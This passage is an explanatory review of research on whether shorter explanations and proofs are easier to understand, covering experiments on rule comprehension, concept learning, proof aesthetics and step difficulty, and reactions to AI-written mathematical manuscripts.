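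People used these rules to recommend something suitable (simulation), check a recommendation (verification), or say whether a changed circumstance would affect the alien's satisfaction (counterfactual). In separate experiments, the researchers varied the size of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same conditions recurred. An earlier report on this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives an example in which an alien who is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". Later rules can use "windy" without repeating the definition.

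The table gives the extra time for each additional item, estimated from the correct answers.

| What increased | Range | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the explanation | 2 to 10 | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Terms in the conclusion of each rule | 2 to 5 | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Appearances of each condition | 2 to 5 | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

New concepts slowed people the most. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. According to the paper's text, the effects of lines and terms were significant only in the food experiment, but the p-values in its table indicate the medicine experiment instead. The paper probably mixes up the two names.

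None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the added difficulty made people slower instead of less accurate. They expect that people would make more errors under a time limit. The results also cover only 367 of the 900 participants, because the researchers dropped everyone who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over an answer.

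The comparison between lines and concepts isn't entirely fair, because people had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could skim most of the extra lines for the rule that applied. A new concept therefore added a step of reasoning as well as some text. This may be the more useful finding for measuring explanations, since it suggests that the amount of text matters less than how much of it a reader has to use.

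The researchers were also surprised that people took longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions wherever they were needed. The difference was 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 seconds in the medicine experiment. These experiments measured the extra time a new definition takes, but gave people little chance to get used to the definition and benefit from it, because the rules used each named concept only twice and every question was about a new alien. The result therefore may not count against definitions and lemmas in formal proofs, which they can make enormously shorter.

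Familiarity can greatly affect how easy an explanation is to understand. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Someone who has heard of these agencies has three things to remember instead of nine. Similarly, a definition may make a proof much easier for mathematicians who have used it for years, even if it would slow down a crowd worker who first saw it a minute ago.

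The task also mattered about as much as the explanation. Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. People may be able to predict an output quickly from an explanation but still be slow to work out what would change that output.

### Categories with a short rule

Researchers have also tested whether people learn a category more easily if a short rule describes it. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) reports experiments in which 215 people learned to recognise species of imaginary amoebas. The amoebas' nuclei differed in three or four features, such as size and shading, each with two possible values. People saw all the amoebas for 10 to 20 seconds, with the members of the species in one group and the rest in another. They then classified the amoebas one at a time.

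The participants never saw a written rule. Feldman compared their accuracy with the length of the shortest formula that described the species using only "and", "or" and "not", where length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. "Large" has a length of 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" has a length of 4 and can't be made shorter using only those three words.

The species covered 41 logically distinct types in six families. People were less accurate when the formula was longer. Formula length and the choice of which group to call the species together explained about half the variation in average accuracy. Within individual families, length explained between 37% and 98% of the variation, but the highest figures are weak evidence because two of the families contain only three types each.

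Any measure based on length has trouble explaining why it matters which group is called the species. If the amoebas outside the species become the species, the new rule is the opposite of the old one, and its shortest formula is equally long. Yet people consistently did better when the smaller group was the species. Similarly, "large and dark" is easier to learn than "large or dark" because it describes a smaller group, although both have a length of 2.

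Feldman's most striking claim was that the lengths of the formulas precisely predict the order of difficulty of six types of category that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961. In each type, four of eight objects belong to the category. People find type I the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and finally type VI.

However, some of his formulas aren't the shortest. He points out that finding the shortest formula is impractical in general, so he used approximate methods such as factoring. With only three features, we can check the lengths by hand. His formula for type III has a length of 6, but "round and light, or not round and small" describes such a category with a length of 4. The last column of the table shows what happens if the language also has a word for "exactly one of these two".

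| Type | Feldman's length | Shortest with "and", "or", "not" | Shortest with "exactly one of" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With the correct lengths, type III is as long as type II, although people find type II easier. Types III, IV and V have different lengths, although people find them about equally hard. Adding the extra word makes length match difficulty even less well, because the type that people find hardest becomes shorter than types III and IV. Any description length depends on the language used. Feldman's choice of "and", "or" and "not" works fairly well, but the evidence that it is the right language for people is that it roughly fits their results.

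In a commentary in the same journal, *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the finding important but noted that it came from a restricted domain and asked how far it might generalise. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) extended the idea to a wide range of categories defined on two dimensions, some regular and some very irregular. Description length again accounted well for how people did. In later work on rule learning, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), including Feldman, describe the 2000 study as a high point of research that tried to predict difficulty from the form of a rule. Feldman had written that length left a good deal unexplained, especially with four features, and suspected that unknown strategies were involved.

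These experiments suggest that people would find it easier to learn a network's behaviour from examples if that behaviour had a short description. The digit network's behaviour should be easy to learn this way, since "give the larger" covers all hundred pairs. But the experiments are about the thing being learned, not a text that explains it, so they don't show which of two written explanations of the same behaviour a reader would find easier.

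### When people prefer the longer rule

People may also judge an explanation by whether it convinces them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls this *plausibility* and distinguishes it from *comprehensibility*, which it measures by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases. One of its examples is a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but which nobody would believe. Another model predicts that tomorrow will be about as warm as today. It is also easy to apply, and it is usually close to the truth, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted an explanation.

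In one study, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements about rules that computers had learned in four domains. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they weakly preferred longer ones. This went against the usual assumption in machine learning that simpler rules are easier to interpret. Pazzani had complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand.

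Fürnkranz and colleagues connect their result with the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Suppose that under one rule a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, and under another it is poisonous if it smells foul and has a ring on its stalk. The second rule covers fewer mushrooms, but the ring may sound like a further reason to think a mushroom is poisonous. The tautologies in Borgwardt's long proofs gave readers no further reason to believe anything, which may be why the students disliked the extra length.

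Other research is less consistent. Lage and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who found that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. They also cite a study of medical software by Bussone and colleagues (2015), in which very detailed explanations made users trust the software more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

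The study by Fürnkranz and colleagues was about how plausible people find rules, so a preference for longer rules doesn't show that people can use them better. Because of that preference, though, a developer who asked people to choose the most convincing explanation could end up rewarding length. Asking which explanation was easiest to read might reward brevity instead.

### What mathematicians call simple

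Mathematicians often say that the most beautiful proofs are short and simple, which, if true, would be some evidence that experts value brevity. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) tested part of this belief in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* with 255 mathematicians, including 146 PhD students. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it.

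"Beautiful" and "simple" were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was only slightly higher, at 0.15, while the correlation between "beautiful" and "enlightening" was 0.57. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that the belief that beautiful proofs are simple may come from memory. Simple sentences are easier to remember than complicated ones, and if the same is true of proofs, mathematicians who try to think of a beautiful proof will tend to think of a simple one.

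The ratings fell along four largely independent dimensions, which the researchers named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Simple" belongs to the intricacy dimension, at the opposite end from "dense", "difficult", "confusing" and "tedious", so mathematicians seem to use it to mean something close to "easy to follow". We can infer little about length from this, because the list did not include "short" or "long". The closest word was probably "minimal", which was only weakly related to intricacy, and mathematicians may have taken it to refer to a proof's assumptions instead of its length.

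More suggestively, mathematicians who described a proof as "dense" also tended to call it difficult, and a proof becomes denser when its author cuts words but keeps all the ideas. "Tedious" also tended to go with "difficult", and a proof can be tedious because it spells out too much. This fits the idea that a proof can be too long or too short, although the mathematicians rated different proofs and nobody changed the length of any of them. The mathematicians had also volunteered, so they may not be typical.

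The mathematicians might also have disagreed about a single proof. In a separate study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to assess one proof on the four dimensions and found widespread disagreement on all of them, including intricacy. A symbol count can't capture these differences between expert readers.

More recently, Kinnear and Inglis studied whether people have to understand a proof to find it beautiful, in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* (2025). They asked undergraduates to judge the aesthetics of a proof and assessed their understanding in three ways. Students who said they understood the proof better also tended to rate it more highly, but the relationship was only moderate. Inglis discusses the question for a wider audience in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*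 (2026). Neither beauty nor a feeling of understanding seems a safe substitute for a comprehension test. This research also did not vary the length of the proof.

### Where shorter means easier

Whether shorter explanations are easier depends on what people have to do with them. The table leaves out beauty because the research on it did not compare proofs of different lengths.

| Task | Longest and shortest versions | Effect of greater length |
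|---|---|---|
| Apply rules to a case, without a time limit | 2 and 10 lines | Slower, with no clear change in accuracy |
| Learn a category in a limited time | Formulas of length 1 and at least 10 | Less accurate |
| Rate the difficulty of a proof | About 150 and 270 words in one example | Slightly harder |
| Judge whether a rule is plausible | Learned rules in four domains | No difference, or more plausible |
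| Answer questions about a proof | Not tested | Unknown |

The results for speed and accuracy are consistent if a longer explanation mainly takes more time to follow. People who can take as long as they need still get the right answer from ten lines of rules. In Feldman's experiments, participants could look at the amoebas for only a few seconds, and they made more mistakes when the categories were more complicated. Slack and colleagues also found more mistakes as the number of operations in a model grew, perhaps because many of their participants didn't take the time the longer calculations needed.

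A long enough explanation may be worse than none. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, this was true of an eight-feature formula for apartment prices shown to laypeople. Researchers who read proofs about neural networks could presumably handle many more than eight numbers, but no one has measured their limit.

All of these experiments varied something that people read or had to learn. Proof length in the compact-proofs work measures the trace, which people don't read. They would read the general argument $Q$, which may well get harder when the trace gets shorter. For the largest-number networks, the sub-cubic proof takes a machine much less computation to check than the cubic one, but its argument also needs a table of gaps and a separate treatment of numbers too close to the largest. If new concepts are as hard for readers of compact proofs as they were for Lage's participants,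 many people would find the shorter proof harder to follow.

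## The difficulty of a single step

If one step of a proof leads from A to B and the next from B to C, the author can shorten the proof by going straight from A to C. But readers then have to think of B themselves, so merging the steps often increases *step difficulty*, how hard it is for a person to see that one inference is valid.

### Merging until one step is left

Borgwardt and colleagues explain that in description logic, a fully merged proof, such as the one-step version about cell cultures, leads directly from a *justification* to the conclusion. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the full list of statements and $\alpha$ is the conclusion, a justification is a set $\mathcal{J} \subseteq \mathcal{O}$ such that $\alpha$ follows from $\mathcal{J}$ but would no longer follow if any statement were removed from $\mathcal{J}$.

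For the conclusion that there are no cell cultures, the justification has five statements:

- Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object.
- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

Few readers would see at once that these statements rule out cell cultures. The short proof from the students' rating experiment gets there in five steps:

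1. Every cell culture is a material object, so it contains an atom.
2. It contains only cells, so it contains something that is both an atom and a cell.
3. Every cell is a compound, so anything that is both an atom and a cell is both an atom and a compound.
4. Nothing is both an atom and a compound, so nothing is both an atom and a cell.
5. Therefore, there are no cell cultures.

| Version | Steps | Longest chain of steps that build on each other |
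|---|---|---|
| Long proof | 11 | 6 |
| Short proof | 5 | 3 |
| Justification alone | 1 | 1 |

The justification is the simplest version by either count. Borgwardt and colleagues did not give it to students on its own, because they had deliberately chosen examples that earlier research had found difficult.

Step 2 is probably the hardest of the five. It combines a statement about something a cell culture contains with one about the only things it contains. Many students struggled with this kind of inference when it was written in formulas, but found it much easier in words or the second time they saw one. The long proof contains almost the same step, so removing six steps did not make this one easier.

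Intermediate steps also help readers find mistakes in the premises. Each of the five statements about cell cultures sounds reasonable, but the first strange consequence is that a cell culture contains something that is both an atom and a cell. This suggests that "contains only cells" is the mistake, since a cell culture also contains the atoms its cells are made of. A reader given only the justification would have to work this out without help.

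### When merging helps

Suppose that 90% of readers can follow each of two steps, and that following one is independent of following the other. Then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, can follow both. If the two steps are merged into one that only 60% can follow, the proof is half as long, but about a quarter fewer readers can follow it.

Merging the two steps would help if, say, 95% of readers could follow the merged step. This may be what happens when an author removes a tautology. A longer chain of easy steps can also be worse than one hard step. If 90% of the remaining readers can follow each step, 66% are left after four steps but only 59% after five, which is fewer than if there were a single step that 60% could follow.

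In general, if $p_i$ is the share of readers who can follow step $i$, the share who can follow a whole proof with $n$ independent steps is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Readers differ in skill, and someone who gets lost at one step is probably more likely to get lost at another. In the extreme case, anyone who can follow a hard step can also follow every easier one, so the share of readers who can follow the whole proof is the share who can follow its hardest step. If a proof has ten steps and 90% of readers can follow each one, then 90% can follow the whole proof, compared with 35% if the steps were independent. Splitting a hard step into easy ones is therefore more useful if the same readers tend to get lost each time.

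### Scoring the steps

These percentages are invented, but researchers have tried to estimate the difficulty of real steps. Horridge and colleagues developed a score for how hard it is to get from a justification to its conclusion. According to Borgwardt and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues used around 500 collections of statements to find individual inference rules that people could understand, then built a probabilistic model of how understandable a proof is when it uses a few such rules. Horridge's score applies to a single step and Nguyen's model to short proofs, so we can't assume that either works for a proof with hundreds of steps.

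We can combine step scores into a score for a whole proof in several ways. One is to add them. If a share $p$ of readers can follow a step, we can define its difficulty as $-\log_2 p$, which is 0.15 if 90% of readers can follow it and 0.74 if 60% can. Adding these difficulties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total makes sense if the steps are independent. Another option is to use only the hardest step, which makes sense if anyone who can follow that step can follow the rest. We can also measure a proof's *depth*, the longest chain of steps that build on each other, which may matter if readers have to remember each result until they use it.

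Depth has the same weakness as counting steps, because the justification always gets the best possible score. Scoring a proof by its hardest step alone would make a brute-force proof about a neural network one of the easiest to follow, because almost every step is a single addition or multiplication. Adding up the difficulty of all the steps avoids both problems if the step scores are accurate. The justification gets a high difficulty score for its one hard step, and the brute-force proof gets one because its many tiny difficulties add up. Even if only one reader in a billion went wrong at any given step, practically nobody would get through the $2^{47}$ operations needed for the largest-number networks without a mistake.

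Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues applied Horridge's score to the individual steps of computer-generated proofs in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020). They compared proofs from ELK, a program with a fixed set of inference rules, with proofs from their own method, which works by *forgetting*. Forgetting a word means replacing a set of statements with a new set that doesn't use the word but has the same consequences for everything else.

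For example, suppose that every surgeon is a doctor, every doctor treats a patient, and anyone who treats something is a carer. The program has to prove that every surgeon is a carer. Forgetting "patient" leaves "every doctor treats something". Forgetting "doctor" then gives "every surgeon treats something", and forgetting "treats" gives the conclusion. To make the proof more compact, the program skips simple steps that have only one premise, so it leaves out "every doctor treats something".

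These proofs were often better than ELK's by several measures that a computer can calculate. But Alrabbaa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out tautologies may make a proof harder to follow, and that each step may take readers more effort because the method has no fixed set of rules to learn. The order in which the program forgets words also affects how much of the reasoning a reader sees. Forgetting "treats" too early hides any reasoning about the things being treated, so the program usually leaves such words until last.

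### The cost of finding the best proof

Even with a perfect measure, a computer would still have to find the proof with the best score. Alrabbaa and colleagues studied this problem using the number of statements in a proof as the measure. They assume that a program has already listed every step that might be useful, and that the size of this list is at most polynomial in the size of the input. The remaining task is to choose steps from the list that form a proof.

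They proved that deciding whether there is a proof with at most $n$ statements is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. But the problem becomes much easier if the proof has to be a tree, in which the author must prove a statement again each time it is used. If $S$ is the set of statements from which a step derives $d$, the size of a tree proof of $d$ is

$$W(d) = 1 + \sum_{v \in S} W(v)$$

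A program can start from the premises and repeatedly settle the remaining statement that is easiest to prove, much as route-planning software finds the shortest route. This takes polynomial time. The method no longer works if the proof can reuse statements, because the difficulty of proving a statement then depends on what else is already in the proof.

These theorems are about size, but they also have implications for step difficulty. The table assumes someone has already assigned a difficulty to every step.

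| What to minimise | Proofs that can reuse statements | Tree proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Total difficulty | At least as hard | Polynomial time |
| Difficulty of the hardest step | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Depth | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Alrabbaa and colleagues proved the results in the top row, and the others follow from short arguments. For total difficulty, the same method works for trees if we replace the 1 in the formula with the difficulty of the step. With reuse, counting statements is the special case in which every statement adds the same amount to the total, so minimising total difficulty can't be easier in general than minimising the number of statements. To minimise the difficulty of the hardest step, a program can delete all steps above some level of difficulty, check whether the conclusion still follows,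 and repeat this for other levels. To minimise depth, it can derive everything that follows in one step, then in two, and so on until it reaches the conclusion.

If the list of possible steps is exponentially long, finding a small proof can be much harder. Alrabbaa and colleagues settled every such case except tree proofs with $n$ written in binary, for which they showed that exponential time is enough but not whether it is necessary.

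The difference between trees and other proofs may not matter much in practice. In 1,573 tasks from real collections of medical and other statements, the smallest tree was always the smallest proof with its reused statements written out each time they were used. For proofs like these, the lack of reliable difficulty scores is probably a bigger obstacle to finding the easiest one than the computation.

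### Keeping linked steps together

Two proofs with exactly the same steps may still differ in how easy they are to read, because their authors can put the steps in a different order. Pak (2014), in *Improving Legibility of Natural Deduction Proofs Is Not Trivial*, studied this for Mizar, a proof-checking system whose language resembles ordinary mathematical prose. In everyday terms, one of Pak's examples goes roughly like this:

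1. Anna has a cold.
2. If Anna has a cold, she is contagious.
3. If Anna is contagious, everyone is at risk.
4. If Anna is contagious, Ben is at risk (from 3).
5. Anna is contagious (from 1 and 2).
6. Ben is at risk (from 4 and 5).

Only steps 4 and 6 use the line directly before them. At step 5, the reader has to go back to the beginning. In the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6, three steps use the line directly before them, which is the most any order allows.

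Pak's first criterion for ordering a proof is the number of steps that use the step immediately before them. The second favours orders that keep as many references as possible within unbroken runs, in which each step uses the one before it. Both criteria depend on whether linked steps are next to each other or in the same run, not on the number of lines between them. Pak proved that finding the best order is NP-complete for both, so practical tools find a reasonably good order instead.

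The criteria are based on Behaghel's law, a linguistic principle that closely related ideas are placed close together in a sentence. Pak assumes that the same applies to proofs, since readers can keep only a few recent statements in mind, but does not test this on readers. If the assumption is right, reordering a proof can make it easier to follow, but no measure of length can detect this because the symbols, steps and inferences stay the same.

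Mizar also has a tool that finds unnecessary steps in a proof. If step C cites B, and B cites A, the tool checks whether C could cite A directly. If it could, deleting B would shorten the proof, but Pak warns that a step the checker can do without may be crucial for a human reader. The developers therefore let the proof's author decide whether to delete it. The checker often accepts inferences that people don't find obvious, and rejects others that they do.

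### What students find easier

In *Reflective Groupwork for Introductory Proof-Writing Courses*, Pi, Davis and colleagues (2023) asked groups of students what makes a proof easier to understand. The students read a long, detailed proof that dividing one whole number by another gives exactly one quotient and remainder. They then found two other proofs online and explained why one of them was easy to understand.

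Conciseness came up ten times and a clear step-by-step progression nine times. But six answers praised a proof for being comprehensive, and three mentioned examples. One group found the worked example in the long proof helpful but complained that it made the proof "so long and dry".

Another group of students called the long proof easier to understand and a much shorter one "enlightening". They said they could see the main ideas of the short proof at a glance because they already understood the argument. A reader may therefore need the intermediate steps at first and prefer to do without them later. These are opinions about proofs that the students mostly chose themselves, so they don't show which proof would have taught them more.

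### Grading machine-written proofs

Language models can now write many correct proofs of the same result, so these proofs can be compared on a large scale. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Not All Proofs Are Equal*, 2026) gave 382 competition problems to 13 models, which wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared two proofs of the same result only when both were correct, and graded them separately on three properties.

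*Conciseness* is about unnecessary words. A language model shortens the proof $p$ as much as it can without changing the argument, and the score is the ratio

$$C(p) = \frac{|p|}{|\tilde p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the number of words in the original and $|\tilde p|$ the number in the shortened version. A score of 1 means there was nothing to cut. A long proof can therefore count as concise if the argument needs all of its words.

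*Computational ease* is how far a proof avoids tedious calculation and checking of cases. *Cognitive simplicity* is how easy the argument is to follow, including how advanced its techniques are and how many connections the reader has to make. The language model GPT-OSS-120B chose the better of two proofs on each measure.

Petrov and colleagues checked these grades against human judgments. Three of the researchers and one outsider, who had experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared pairs of proofs.

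| Property | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the automatic grade |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58% | 60% |
| Computational ease | 85% | 82% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 81% | 85% |

For the last two properties, the model's choices matched people's about as often as people's choices matched each other. That comparison used only the researchers' own judgements. The outsider judged only 22 pairs per property, but that was enough to suggest that the researchers didn't agree with each other simply because they worked together. All four judges were skilled mathematicians, and a beginner might have chosen differently. They said which proof *looked* simpler, but nobody tested whether they had understood it better.

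Choosing the proof with fewer words matched people's judgements of conciseness only 42% of the time, but people hardly agreed with each other about conciseness. They noticed different kinds of padding and had no systematic way to compare them.

Conciseness was also a poor guide to simplicity. Across the 13 models, the published ratings for the two properties have a rank correlation of only about 0.28. Kimi K2.5 was the third most concise model but one of the worst for cognitive simplicity, while GPT-5.4 was in the middle for conciseness and best for simplicity. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 3.5 times as many words as it needed, partly because it kept restating its goal, but it was still rated higher for simplicity than several more concise models.

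The researchers also asked the models to write more briefly. A mild request reduced the typical model's share of correct, complete solutions by 5.5 percentage points, and a strong request reduced it by 10.9. Asking for proofs that were easier to follow reduced it by only 1.8 points. When asked to be brief, the models started to skip important steps or state them without proof, so they were evidently cutting parts of the argument as well as padding.

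A proof checker can prevent this kind of failure by rejecting any shortened proof with a gap. Petrov and colleagues mention ProofOptimizer, a 2025 project by Gu and colleagues that trains language models to simplify and shorten formal proofs. But as with the Mizar tool, the checker guarantees only that the shorter proof is valid, and a valid proof may still be hard to read. In Lean, one command can call a procedure that searches for the missing steps, so a program can replace ten readable lines with one that doesn't show why the result is true.

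### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. They concern 372 open problems, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Many are more than 100 pages long, and OpenAI published the model's internal reasoning for just ten, as The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports, quoting *The Economist*.

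Early reactions to their readability were poor. The Information Age article describes a senior colleague of its author who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, had he received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that some researchers found explanations that made no sense.

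Peter Woit, who writes a mathematics and physics blog at Columbia University, called the release sloppy and disorganised in a post titled *Slopocalypse*. He suggested that OpenAI could have tried far fewer problems and used the results to learn how to produce readable proofs. He also argued that solving problems, which earns mathematicians credit, is only a proxy for what matters, new understanding. If he is right, the manuscripts are an example of Goodhart's law, with solved problems as the measure.

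These comments come from a few people who had read a small part of the material, some of them within days of its release. They also mix different complaints, since a manuscript can be hard to follow because its steps are too large, because it is badly organised or because it is wrong. OpenAI has already corrected or withdrawn several of the manuscripts. Nobody seems to have tested how well mathematicians understand them, or whether the shorter ones are easier to follow.

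Mathematicians had made similar complaints in September about OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, which suggests that its ideas may be valuable despite the poor presentation.

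That solution came with a version that Lean had checked. But *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who works through all 166 pages will be studying a different proof from the one Lean checked.
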